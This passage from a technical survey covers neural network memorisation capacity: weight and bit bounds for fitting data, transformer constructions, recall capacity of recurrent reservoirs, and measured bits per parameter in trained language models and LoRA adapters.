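If each weight may have only $b$ bits, they need about $K/b$ weights, for any $b$ up to about $\sqrt K$. They split the data into groups of $b^2$ points, build a small network for each group and connect these networks one after another, so that each adds its output to the running total. Apart from logarithmic factors, the counting argument shows that no network can do better. For a million points with two possible labels, the limits are:

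| Bits per weight | Minimum number of weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 16 | 62,500 |
| 32 | 31,250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 by counting, but on the order of 1,000 by the VC bound |

### When the square root is out of reach

Limited precision is one of three conditions under which a network again needs about $K$ weights. The other two apply even when the weights have unlimited precision.

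When labels are real numbers, a network needs at least as many weights as labels to fit every combination of them. For a fixed set of points, the network turns $P$ weights into $K$ outputs. If $P$ is smaller than $K$, the possible outputs form a set of at most $P$ dimensions in a $K$-dimensional space, so they miss almost every combination of labels. The network of Zhang and colleagues, which has one hidden layer, can fit real labels on any distinct points, and for large datasets it uses only about twice the minimum number of weights.

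Crowded points have the same effect. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs at least $(K-1)/2$ weights to fit every set of $K$ distinct points, even with only two labels. In the construction above, crowding makes the addresses longer, because the network needs about $K$ digits to distinguish two points that are $2^{-K}$ apart. Yang and Yang cite a recent proof by Siegel that a network already needs about $K$ weights when the minimum distance between points shrinks exponentially with $K$.

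The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, except in Sontag's bound. "Separated" means the minimum distance shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/K$.

| Labels | Points | Bits per weight | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Distinct | Unlimited | $K$ |
| Two classes | Distinct, possibly very close | Unlimited | At least $(K-1)/2$ |
| Finite list | Separated | Unlimited | $\sqrt K$ |
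| Finite list | Separated | $b$, up to about $\sqrt K$ | $K/b$ |

### Width against depth

A network can fit $K$ points with about $\sqrt K$ weights only if it is very deep. Bartlett and colleagues bound the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $L$ layers and $P$ weights by order $PL\log P$, so it needs roughly $K/L$ weights to fit $K$ points. Vardi and colleagues match this bound by running many small deep networks side by side, each fitting $L^2$ points. To fit a million points, a network needs about 100,000 weights if it has ten layers and about 1,000 if it has a thousand, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

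Yang and Yang describe the full range of shapes. For a fixed number of classes, they construct a network of width $W$ and depth $L$ that fits any $K$ points at least $\delta$ apart, with

$$W^2L^2\ \text{of order}\ K\log(1/\delta).$$

They also prove that $W^2L^2$ must be at least of order $K/\log(1/\delta)$. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors if the points meet the separation condition in the table.

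Such a network has about $WL$ units and $W^2L$ weights. Under the formula, the number of units therefore stays near $\sqrt K$ for every shape, while the number of weights falls as the network gets deeper. A network of width 100 with 10 layers and one of width 10 with 100 layers both have 1,000 units, but the wider network has about 100,000 weights and the deeper one about 10,000. Extra width is useful because a wider layer can read several digits at once, but reading $m$ digits in a single layer takes on the order of $2^m$ units.

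The omitted factors are large. For the million points in the earlier example, Yang and Yang's formulas give a network 20 units wide and about 22,000 layers deep, with about 9.3 million weights if every connection between neighbouring layers is counted. With the same spacing and dimension, the number of weights drops below the number of points only at around 100 million points. Vardi and colleagues say they preferred a simple construction to one with better constants, so these figures are not the best possible. Still, the square root describes how the requirement grows and doesn't provide a compact design for datasets of ordinary size.

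### Transformers

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of $d$ numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately with the same weights. Kajitsuka and Sato, in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, first consider next-token prediction, where each of $K$ sequences has one label. About $\sqrt K$ weights are enough to memorise the labels, and this number barely depends on the sequence length $n$.

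Their network begins with a feed-forward part that assigns a number to each token. A single attention layer averages these numbers to give each sequence a unique number, and a second feed-forward part uses the method of Vardi and colleagues to look up the label. The first part can stay small because counting the occurrences of at most $K$ well-chosen words is enough to tell $K$ sequences apart, and all other words can receive the number 0. Averaging ignores word order, so two sequences with the same tokens in a different order and the same last token must have the same label, unless the tokens also encode their positions.

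An ordinary feed-forward network that reads the whole sequence at once needs at least $d\times n$ weights just to take in the input. A transformer avoids this by reusing the same weights for every token.

In sequence-to-sequence prediction every token has its own label, which gives $nK$ labels and raises the number of weights to about $\sqrt{nK}$. A million sequences of 1,000 tokens have a billion labels, which takes on the order of 32,000 weights instead of 1,000. The same counting argument implies that each of those weights would need about 32,000 bits, and that a transformer with 32-bit weights would need at least 31.25 million weights.

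Kajitsuka and Sato proved that $\sqrt{nK}$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors for hardmax attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. They leave open whether softmax attention, the kind transformers use, could work with fewer weights. Since one averaging layer is enough to identify the sequences, they conclude that the bottleneck is in the feed-forward layers, which must attach a label to each token.

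The square root also disappears for transformers when the outputs are real-valued. In *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025) consider outputs that are sequences of $d$-dimensional vectors, possibly shorter than the inputs. If the output sequences have $M$ vectors in total, a transformer can reproduce all of them exactly with on the order of $dM$ weights. The attention layers gather the tokens of a sequence into clusters, and the feed-forward layers move the clusters to the required vectors. At least $dM$ weights are necessary, by essentially the same dimension argument as for real labels.

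The number of weights the transformer needs does not depend on the length of the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens, each with an output of 50 vectors, and $d=512$. The outputs contain 25.6 million numbers in total, so the transformer needs on the order of that many weights. A feed-forward construction that treats each document as one long vector needs on the order of 5 billion. The theorem covers softmax attention, but Alcalde and colleagues do not limit the size of the weights.

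### The dispute over precision

Theorists count weights to compare architectures. Kajitsuka and Sato wanted to know whether reusing weights makes transformers more efficient than feed-forward networks. If it doesn't, feed-forward networks might be able to replace transformers. Counting bits would reveal less about such differences, because every architecture needs at least $K$ bits for $K$ binary labels, and shallow and deep networks can both come close to that minimum. Only the count of weights shows that depth lets a network use weights with very many bits.

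The number of weights also indicates how much computation a network does for each input. Koyuncu (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation*, notes that an ordinary network performs about one operation per weight. If a network can skip the parts that an input does not need, about $\log K$ operations are enough to recall one of $K$ examples. These counts treat every multiplication as one operation, but a computer takes much longer to multiply numbers with thousands of digits than short ones.

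Critics answer that nobody stores or trains weights of this kind. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, object that the $\sqrt K$ result for transformers requires unbounded precision. They prove that at any fixed precision, some datasets of $K$ sequences need a number of weights proportional to $K$. Apart from logarithmic factors, that many weights is also enough if the vocabulary and sequence length stay fixed. Chain of thought, in which the transformer writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not improve the rate. They also show that for any given size and precision, there is a dataset of at most ten sequences, some of them very long, that no transformer within those limits can fit.

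Rounding causes a further problem. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, point out that most capacity theorems assume exact arithmetic and therefore do not apply to networks on real computers. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. If a network stored the labels of 1,000 points in one such number, at most about 24 of them would survive. Constructions with about $K$ weights can cope with rounding. Park and colleagues proved that threshold and ReLU networks can still fit $K$ examples with a number of weights proportional to $K$ in common formats, including bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in machine learning. (For ReLU networks, the inputs have to meet a mild condition.)

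Long weights can also be replaced with short ones. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) gives a method for converting a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with low-precision weights, using about the same amount of memory. For example, 1,000 layers can build up a 1,000-digit binary number if each layer doubles the current value and adds 0 or 1. The number of weights again increases, as it must by the counting argument. The conversion shortens only the weights, so the signals between layers may still need many digits.

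The two sides do not disagree about any theorem. Vardi and colleagues prove themselves that long weights are unavoidable below $K$ weights, and acknowledge that such networks are difficult to implement on machines with finite precision. But for the question of how much a network can store, bits are the better unit, because a count of weights can stay the same while the stored information grows without limit. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which networks with a fixed number of units approximate a whole class of functions to any accuracy. Better accuracy requires a larger integer among the weights, and the number of bits grows accordingly. (ReLU networks of fixed size could not do this, since their output has a limited number of straight pieces.)

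Vardi and colleagues, and later Yang and Yang, leave open whether training by gradient descent can find these compact solutions, which fit $K$ examples with far fewer than $K$ weights. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random facts. On the larger datasets, the models stored only about two bits per parameter, whereas the square-root constructions rely on hundreds or thousands.

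## Whether a recall score describes the network or its input

Researchers measure linear recall capacity by feeding an input they choose through the network. For two decades they have used the score to compare network designs, especially for echo state networks, where training cannot correct a poor choice of internal weights. These comparisons make sense only if differences in the score come from the networks. But almost all random linear networks have the same score, and a single nonlinear network can score very high or very low depending on the strength of its input.

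### Almost all linear networks tie

The result for linear networks uses an idea from control theory. Suppose an engineer can choose the inputs to a linear network and wants to steer its state to some target. Each input pushes the state along the direction $\mathbf{v}$ of the input weights, and the recurrent weights $\mathbf{W}$ then turn that push into $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{v}$ and so on. The controllability matrix has the first $N$ of these directions as its columns:

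$$\big(\mathbf{v}\;|\;\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}\;|\;\cdots\;|\;\mathbf{W}^{N-1}\mathbf{v}\big).$$

Its rank is the number of independent directions among them. The engineer can reach every state if and only if the rank is $N$.

Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that the linear recall capacity of a noiseless linear network equals this rank, provided the inputs are uncorrelated over time and $\mathbf{W}$ meets a mild technical condition. Jaeger had already shown that the score is $N$ if and only if the rank is $N$, and researchers had long assumed the general result without proof. The proof restricts the network to the space of states it can reach. The covariance matrix has an inverse there, so the sum rule applies and shows that the capacity equals the dimension of that space.

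According to *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, if all the weights are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the rank is $N$ with probability 1. The total therefore cannot be used to compare random linear networks of the same size, and there is no point in searching for the design with the highest total. The input weights do not affect the scores at individual delays either.

The shape of the recall curve can still vary. In a ring of $N$ units where each unit passes its activity to the next, multiplied by $\rho$, the last $N$ inputs each score $1-\rho^{2N}$, and each earlier block of $N$ inputs scores $\rho^{2N}$ times as much as the block after it. With 100 units, the total is 100 for both $\rho=0.9$ and $\rho=0.99$. With $\rho=0.9$, recall of the last 100 inputs is almost perfect. With $\rho=0.99$, these inputs score about 0.87 each and the 100 before them about 0.12 each.

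### Why measured scores fell short

Many published measurements of linear networks gave totals well below $N$. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* attributes the gap to numerical error. The usual formula requires inverting the covariance matrix of the state, which is inaccurate when the directions $\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{v}$ are nearly linearly dependent. In a typical random network, each new direction lies closer to the span of the earlier ones. The length of its component perpendicular to that span is roughly the product of the $k$ largest eigenvalue magnitudes of $\mathbf{W}$.

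For a random network of 100 units whose largest eigenvalue has size 0.9, this product is about $2\times10^{-8}$ after 60 steps. The covariance matrix contains its square, about $4\times10^{-16}$, which is close to the relative precision of double-precision arithmetic, about $2\times10^{-16}$. By this estimate, rounding loses roughly 40 of the 100 directions. In an orthogonal network scaled by 0.9, every eigenvalue has size 0.9, so the new part is still about $3\times10^{-5}$ after 99 steps and no direction is lost. Orthogonal networks can therefore seem to have more memory than other random networks even when the true totals are equal.

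Estimates from simulated data can also be too high. In a network of $N$ units, chance correlations in a sample of $T$ time steps raise the score at delay $k$ by about $N/(T-k)$. With 100 units, 10,000 steps and delays up to 500, this adds about 5 to the total score. With 1,000 steps it adds about 69, although the true total cannot exceed 100.

The remedy is to avoid the inverse. One puts many directions side by side in a matrix $\mathbf{K}=(\mathbf{v}\,|\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}\,|\cdots|\,\mathbf{W}^{m-1}\mathbf{v})$, with $m$ larger than $N$. The scores are, to a close approximation, the diagonal entries of $\mathbf{K}^T(\mathbf{K}\mathbf{K}^T)^{-1}\mathbf{K}$. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives $\mathbf{K}=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{Q}^T$. The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ and of $\mathbf{Q}$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\mathbf{S}$ contains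 only stretching factors. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbf{K}^T(\mathbf{K}\mathbf{K}^T)^{-1}\mathbf{K}=\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^T.$$

The tiny stretching factors that caused the trouble cancel out. Because $\mathbf{Q}$ has $N$ columns of length 1, the total is $N by construction, so the method shows the shape of the curve but does not independently test the theorem. Rounding can still distort the curve, for instance by making recall rise with delay, which never happens in the exact curve. The refined method averages over many random choices of $\mathbf{v}$ (1,000 in the simulations), which is legitimate because $\mathbf{v}$ does not affect the true scores.

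### Strong and weak inputs

The argument against comparing networks by their scores became stronger when Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, turned to units that saturate. Their network follows

$$\mathbf{x}(n)=\varphi\big(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}(n-1)+\mathbf{v}\,s(n)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ acts on each unit separately. It leaves totals smaller than $\delta$ in size unchanged, and outputs 1 or −1 once the total exceeds $D$ in size. The input is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. The norm $\|\mathbf{W}\|$, which is the largest factor by which $\mathbf{W}$ can stretch a state, must be below 1.

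They proved that the total score, counted from delay 0, is 1 if

$$\sigma>\frac{\sqrt N\,\|\mathbf{W}\|+D}{\min_i|v_i|},$$

and that for almost all random weights it is $N$ if

$$\sigma<\frac{\delta\,(1-\|\mathbf{W}\|)}{\sqrt N\,\max_i|v_i|}.$$

Take a network of 100 units with norm 0.9, input weights between 0.5 and 1 in size, $\delta=0.5$ and $D=2$.

When the input is strong enough, the state depends only on the current input. Each of the 100 units has an activity of at most 1 in size, so the state has a length of at most $\sqrt{100}=10$. The recurrent weights can therefore add at most 9 to any unit's total, while the input adds at least $0.5\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 22, the input adds more than 11, so every total exceeds 2 in size and has its sign set by the current input. The state then has only two possible values, one for each input, and a readout can recover the current input perfectly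 but none of the earlier ones. The recall score summed over delays is 1, or 0 if the sum starts at delay 1, as Jaeger's did.

**Weak inputs.** As long as all units stay in their linear range, each input adds a vector of length at most $10\sigma$ to the state, and every later step shrinks this contribution to at most nine tenths of its length. The contributions of all inputs therefore add up to a length of at most $10\sigma/(1-0.9)=100\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 0.005, this is less than 0.5, so no unit ever leaves its linear range. The network then behaves exactly like a linear one, and its total is 100.

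With the same weights, the network thus scores 1 for inputs of size 23 and 100 for inputs of size 0.004. The proof covers only these two extremes. In simulations with 30 units and three kinds of random matrix, the estimated total eventually fell to 1 in every case as the inputs grew stronger.

Ballarin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the existing definition "has no practical value", but they concede at the end of the paper that the score may offer some insight into how a given model handles a given input.

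Even the lowest possible total score depends on the kind of input. It has been given as 1 for independent inputs, but Gonon and colleagues proved only that the total lies between 0 and $N$ for nonlinear networks. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and extremely strong, nearly every unit encodes only the sign of the current input. A linear readout can recover 75 per cent of the input's variance from that sign, so the total approaches 0.75, which is below the stated minimum of 1.

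### Noise and limited readouts

The linear networks have equal totals only when there is no noise and the readout weights can be any size. Noise makes the totals differ, which is why the two noisy 100-unit delay lines considered earlier had totals of about 25 and 69.

Limiting the readout weights has a similar effect, as White and colleagues' warning about large weights would suggest. A common way to do this is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared readout weights. In a noiseless delay line that keeps a share $\alpha$ of the signal's power at each step, the readout's score for the input $k$ steps ago becomes

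$$1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{\alpha^k+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

With 100 units and $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty lowers the total from 100 to about 54 for $\alpha=0.9$ but leaves it at almost exactly 100 for $\alpha=0.99$.

Numerical errors made the published totals too low as values of the quantity that researchers had defined, but those totals did reflect a real difficulty in reading out old inputs. In the random network described above, the new part of the signal shrinks to about $2\times10^{-8}$ of its original length after 60 steps. Separating an input that old from later ones requires readout weights in the tens of millions, which even slight noise would make useless. Software precision is still an arbitrary limit on which inputs count as recalled, and an explicit noise level or penalty is better.

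Both changes make the score depend on input strength even in a linear network. Multiplying all inputs by ten has the same effect as reducing the penalty to a hundredth of its value. The score then describes a combination of network, input and readout, so comparing networks requires holding the input and readout fixed. This matters little to an engineer who knows what signals a device will receive. The 2025 theorem shows that networks tie at the two extremes of input strength but not how they rank in between, so comparisons at one input strength may still be meaningful.

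### How researchers compute the score now

Milisav, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs*, used recall scores to study whether a nested structure like the brain's improves memory. Their networks had 400 saturating units in eight densely connected modules of 50. In some designs the modules also formed larger groups, but the average number of connections stayed the same. They generated 100 networks for each design.

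The input, a sequence of random numbers between −1 and 1, entered through one module. Readouts for each of the other seven modules were trained by ridge regression on 2,000 time steps to reproduce the input from 1 to 16 steps earlier. The score was the share of variance recovered on a new sequence, averaged over the delays and modules. Designs with more levels of grouping scored higher at all five settings of the overall strength of the recurrent weights.

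This average differs from the total in the theorems. It includes delays only up to 16, although 50 units could in principle hold 50 inputs, so networks with equal totals can have different averages. The ridge penalty can also make their averages differ. Testing on new data avoids the upward bias from scoring a readout on the sample used to fit it.

Further experiments support the view that the wiring caused the differences. When Milisav and colleagues rewired the networks to destroy closed loops without changing each unit's number of connections, recall fell at every setting. By the theorem, however, a gap measured at one input strength may shrink or vanish at another, so such a result may not generalise.

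### Counting nonlinear functions of the input

A saturating unit might hold the product of two past inputs. With independent inputs centred on zero, this adds nothing to linear recall capacity, although the product carries information about both. In 2012 Dambre and others proposed a broader measure, the information processing capacity, which counts such functions as well. Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory*, describe the procedure for inputs $u(n)$ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The targets are products of Legendre polynomials,

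$$P_1(u)=u,\qquad P_2(u)=\tfrac12(3u^2-1),\qquad P_3(u)=\tfrac12(5u^3-3u),\;\dots,$$

each applied to the input at a different delay. For example, $P_2(u(n))\,P_1(u(n-1))$ has degree 3 and reaches back one step. For every target, one trains a linear readout and takes the squared correlation between its output and the target. The sum of these scores is the information processing capacity. The targets of degree 1 are the past inputs themselves, so their scores add up to the linear recall capacity.

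The total cannot exceed $N$ because the targets are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. One can mix the activities of the $N$ units into $N$ uncorrelated signals without changing what a linear readout can produce. A target's score is then the sum of its squared correlations with these signals. For each signal, the squared correlations with all the targets add up to at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 do, so the total over all $N$ signals is at most $N$. The total is exactly $N$ if the influence of old inputs fades, no unit's activity is a weighted sum of the others', and the list of targets is complete.

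When total capacity is fixed, nonlinear functions take up capacity that could otherwise go to linear recall. For example, a unit that outputs only the sign of the current input has a capacity of 1, of which 0.75 is linear, about 0.11 belongs to $P_3$, and the rest belongs to higher odd degrees.

Schulte to Brinke and colleagues measured the same trade-off in an echo state network with 50 units. Total capacity stayed close to 50 at every input strength they tried, as long as the recurrent weights were not too strong. Stronger inputs moved capacity from linear recall to functions of higher degree. Networks with capacity at higher degrees did better on a nested version of XOR, while those with capacity at longer delays were better at identifying which of ten input channels had been active some steps earlier. A drop in linear recall can therefore mean that the network has begun to compute higher-degree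 functions of its inputs. At the strong-input extreme of the 2025 theorem, however, total capacity falls to 1 along with linear recall, because every unit carries the same two-valued signal, apart from its sign.

The 2023 refinement deals with two sources of error, one of which is finite data. With $N$ units and $T$ time steps, chance gives every target a score of about $N/T$. For 50 units and 100,000 time steps, this is only 0.0005, but 10,000 targets that the network does not compute would together add 5 to the total score. The procedure therefore sets all scores below a cut-off to zero.

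The other source of error is the way the input enters the network. Spiking neurons communicate by pulses, so a number must be turned into electric currents or pulses before it can be fed to them. One method assigns different values to different groups of neurons, which already computes nonlinear functions of the number. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues measure the capacity of the encoded input alone, then subtract from the network's capacity everything it could have achieved just by remembering that input.

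The correction can change which of two networks scores higher. With this encoding, a randomly connected network of spiking neurons reached 68.6 per cent of its maximum capacity, and a smaller network modelled on a patch of cortex reached 11 per cent. After the subtraction, the figures were about 2.5 and 4 per cent. The corrected figures are lower limits, because the subtraction may remove some functions that the network did compute. Still, most of the first network's apparent advantage could have come from the encoding.

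### Memory and prediction

Researchers often want a network to remember its input so that it can predict what comes next. The standard recall test cannot assess this predictive ability because its inputs are independent, so past inputs don't help to predict future ones. Gonon and colleagues define a forecasting capacity, the sum of the scores for predicting future inputs from the network's current state, and prove that it is zero for independent inputs.

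Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, studied inputs that are correlated over time. The simplest example has a single unit that follows $x(n+1)=w\,x(n)+s(n)$, with a correlation of $e^{-0.1t}$ between inputs $t$ steps apart. Marzen's formulas give these totals:

| Recurrent weight $w$ | Memory of past inputs | Prediction of future inputs |
|---|---|---|
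| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Approaching 1 | 20.0 | 0 |

The weight that maximises memory reduces the unit's predictive ability to zero. For a linear readout, only the latest value of this input helps to predict its next value, and a unit with $w=0$ holds exactly that latest value. As $w$ approaches 1, the unit instead holds a running average of the whole past, to which the latest value contributes very little.

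The memory column also shows how much of a recall score can come from the input. A single unit's total is at most 1 for independent inputs, but here it reaches 20 because neighbouring inputs are correlated. Gonon and colleagues give an upper bound for correlated inputs of $N\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} |\rho_k|\right)$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between inputs $k$ time steps apart. For one unit and this input, the bound is 20.0, so the unit's total approaches the bound as $w$ approaches 1.

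Adding units raises the limit on memory but not the limit on prediction, which is set by the best linear forecast from the entire past and so depends only on the signal. For an input with a mixture of fast and slow correlations, Marzen calculated a prediction limit of 1.652, and one unit with $w\approx0.8$ came within about 0.002 of it. Randomly generated networks needed about five units to match one optimised unit.

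A large enough network can have both good memory and good prediction. For example, a noiseless delay line of 100 units holds the last 100 inputs, and its readout can form the best linear forecast from all of them. Memory and prediction conflict most in small networks, where retaining information about distant inputs can displace the recent inputs that a forecast needs.

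## How much trained networks store compared with the limits

Expressive and memorisation capacity describe what a network could do with the best possible weights, which training may not find. The number of bits a network stores depends on the weights that a particular training run produces, so it has to be measured in trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that trained networks can hold arbitrary data, by training image classifiers to fit random labels. For the CIFAR-10 training images, which have ten classes, those labels come to about 166,000 bits, and the networks had more than a million weights each. The networks could have stored more, but the experiment did not show how much. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo had tried to measure the limit in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). With careful tuning, all the common recurrent architectures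 stored about 5 bits per parameter, and could also hold roughly one number per unit from their past inputs.

### Random sequences

Morris and colleagues define what a trained model $\hat\theta$ has stored about a text $x$ as

$$H(x\mid\theta)-H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text, and $\theta$ is a reference model that captures the general distribution of the data. The shortest description cannot be computed, so Morris and colleagues instead use the length of a code based on a language model. Arithmetic coding encodes any text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $x$. A token with probability ¼ takes two bits, and a token that the model predicts with near certainty takes almost none.

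Their main experiment trains models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. Because one sequence contains no information about any other, if a trained model encodes a training sequence in 100 bits, the other 604 must be in its weights.

For small datasets, the total saving grows by nearly 704 bits with every added sequence, because the model memorises everything. Once the dataset passes a certain size, the saving stops growing. For an eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters, trained in 16-bit precision, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences.

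Morris and colleagues take the height of this plateau as the model's capacity. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit training and 3.83 in 32-bit training. Individual models trained in 16-bit ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, with no consistent trend with model size.

These numbers are lower bounds, since better training might have led the models to store more. Each run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model with 35,700 training sequences processed each one about 57,000 times. With eight million sequences, each appeared only 256 times, and the stored total was still below the plateau when training ended.

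### Memorisation and generalisation on real text

Real text has patterns, so the reference model matters again. Morris and colleagues used web text cut into pieces of 64 tokens, with duplicates removed. Their reference was either a model of the same size trained on the whole collection or a stronger model that compressed the text best. Suppose the reference encodes a passage in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150. The 50 bits saved count as memorised. If the trained model uses 230 bits, the count is zero, because anyone with both models would use the shorter code.

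The stored total, measured against the stronger reference, first rose with the size of the training set and then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the information in the data approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual texts has to share information between them, and so begins to generalise.

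They also tested whether models could complete a training text from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every text. With large sets, the success rate on training text fell to almost exactly the rate on text the model had never seen, so those successes were not evidence of memorisation.

The choice of reference can distort the count. If the reference is too weak, the count includes ordinary knowledge of English as memorisation. If it is much better than the trained model, the count misses part of what the model stored, because the model rarely predicts the text better than the reference does. Random sequences avoid both problems because their true distribution is known exactly.

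Models can generalise before they reach their memory capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with a compact rule. Some models had an estimated capacity well above the information in the training labels, yet they got unseen examples right as soon as they fitted the training examples. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay called grokking. Spare capacity alone therefore did not determine whether a model memorised first. The change came roughly at the model size where memorising random labels became faster than learning the rule.

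### Facts at two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. The number of possible combinations, $S_0$, makes these attributes worth about 47.6 bits per person. The names carry information as well, because the model has to learn which $N$ of $N_0=160$ million possible names occur. With $p_1$ for the model's average loss on a name and $p_2$ for its summed loss on the attributes, both in natural-logarithm units, the number of bits per parameter is

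$$R=\frac{N\log_2\left(N_0/e^{p_1}\right)+N\log_2\left(S_0/e^{p_2}\right)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. The wording of the sentences around the facts does not count.

For a million people, a perfect model has to hold about 7.3 bits for each person's name and 47.6 bits for their attributes, or 55 million bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, this takes about 27 million parameters.

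GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Removing all the feed-forward layers did not lower the figure with 1,000 presentations, but lowered it by more than a third with 100.

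Irrelevant text in the training data reduced capacity more than any change of architecture did. When there were seven irrelevant tokens for every useful one, the capacity for facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When a special token was put in front of the useful text, capacity fell only by a factor of two. A model trained on the open web may therefore store much less useful knowledge per parameter than one trained on clean biographies.

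### Why extra digits add so little

Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average number of bits stored per parameter, as measured by Morris and colleagues, by only 9 per cent. Their 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers the same range of magnitudes as 32-bit numbers, so the other 16 bits only make each weight more precise. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so the extra bits change a weight by less than 1 per cent.

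Training could use that storage only by setting the fine digits so that they changed the predictions for particular sequences. The square-root constructions do something similar with long chains of layers that extract one digit after another. These experiments give no evidence that gradient descent builds such chains.

Allen-Zhu and Li found further evidence by rounding weights after training. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the 2 bits of knowledge stored per parameter, so the knowledge was in the leading digits. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. Networks with 4-bit weights may be able to hold more than this, because these models were not trained to work with rounded weights.

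*Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the biography experiment with models trained at low precision from the start, down to weights with three possible values. The data contain 2.25 bits per parameter at every precision. A three-valued weight holds at most 1.58 bits, so a model made entirely of such weights could not store all the data even with perfect training. In some runs, the stored knowledge collapsed and then moved back and forth between low and partial levels from one evaluation to the next.

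Prediction error follows a similar pattern. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a scaling law in which lowering precision has an effect like using fewer parameters, and each added bit reduces the error less than the one before.

### Adapters and training time

Many people who fine-tune a language model freeze its weights and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters, where $r$ (the rank) is the inner dimension the thin matrices share.

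Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence method to adapters. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, they measured these numbers of bits per trainable parameter:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
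| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The full model's 3.95 bits is close to the earlier 3.83. Every figure was still rising at the end of training, and those for the LoRA adapters and the full model were rising by 2 to 7 per cent per doubling of training time. The readings after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 per cent too low, enough to explain many disagreements between published numbers.

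Prompt tuning trains a list of extra input vectors and leaves the model unchanged. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and Lin that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ examples of length $N$ with a prompt of length about $\sqrt{nN}$. In practice, ordinary training did not come close to finding such a prompt. The trained prompt stored 0.19 bits per parameter, a sixteenth of what a LoRA adapter of the same size stored.

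Measured capacity can also be low for a trivial reason. On a frozen model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The model's output layer was scaled so low that no token could get a probability above about 2 per cent, which limits the saving to roughly half of each token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that rescales the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained model. The low first result therefore does not show that adapters rely on features learned in earlier training.

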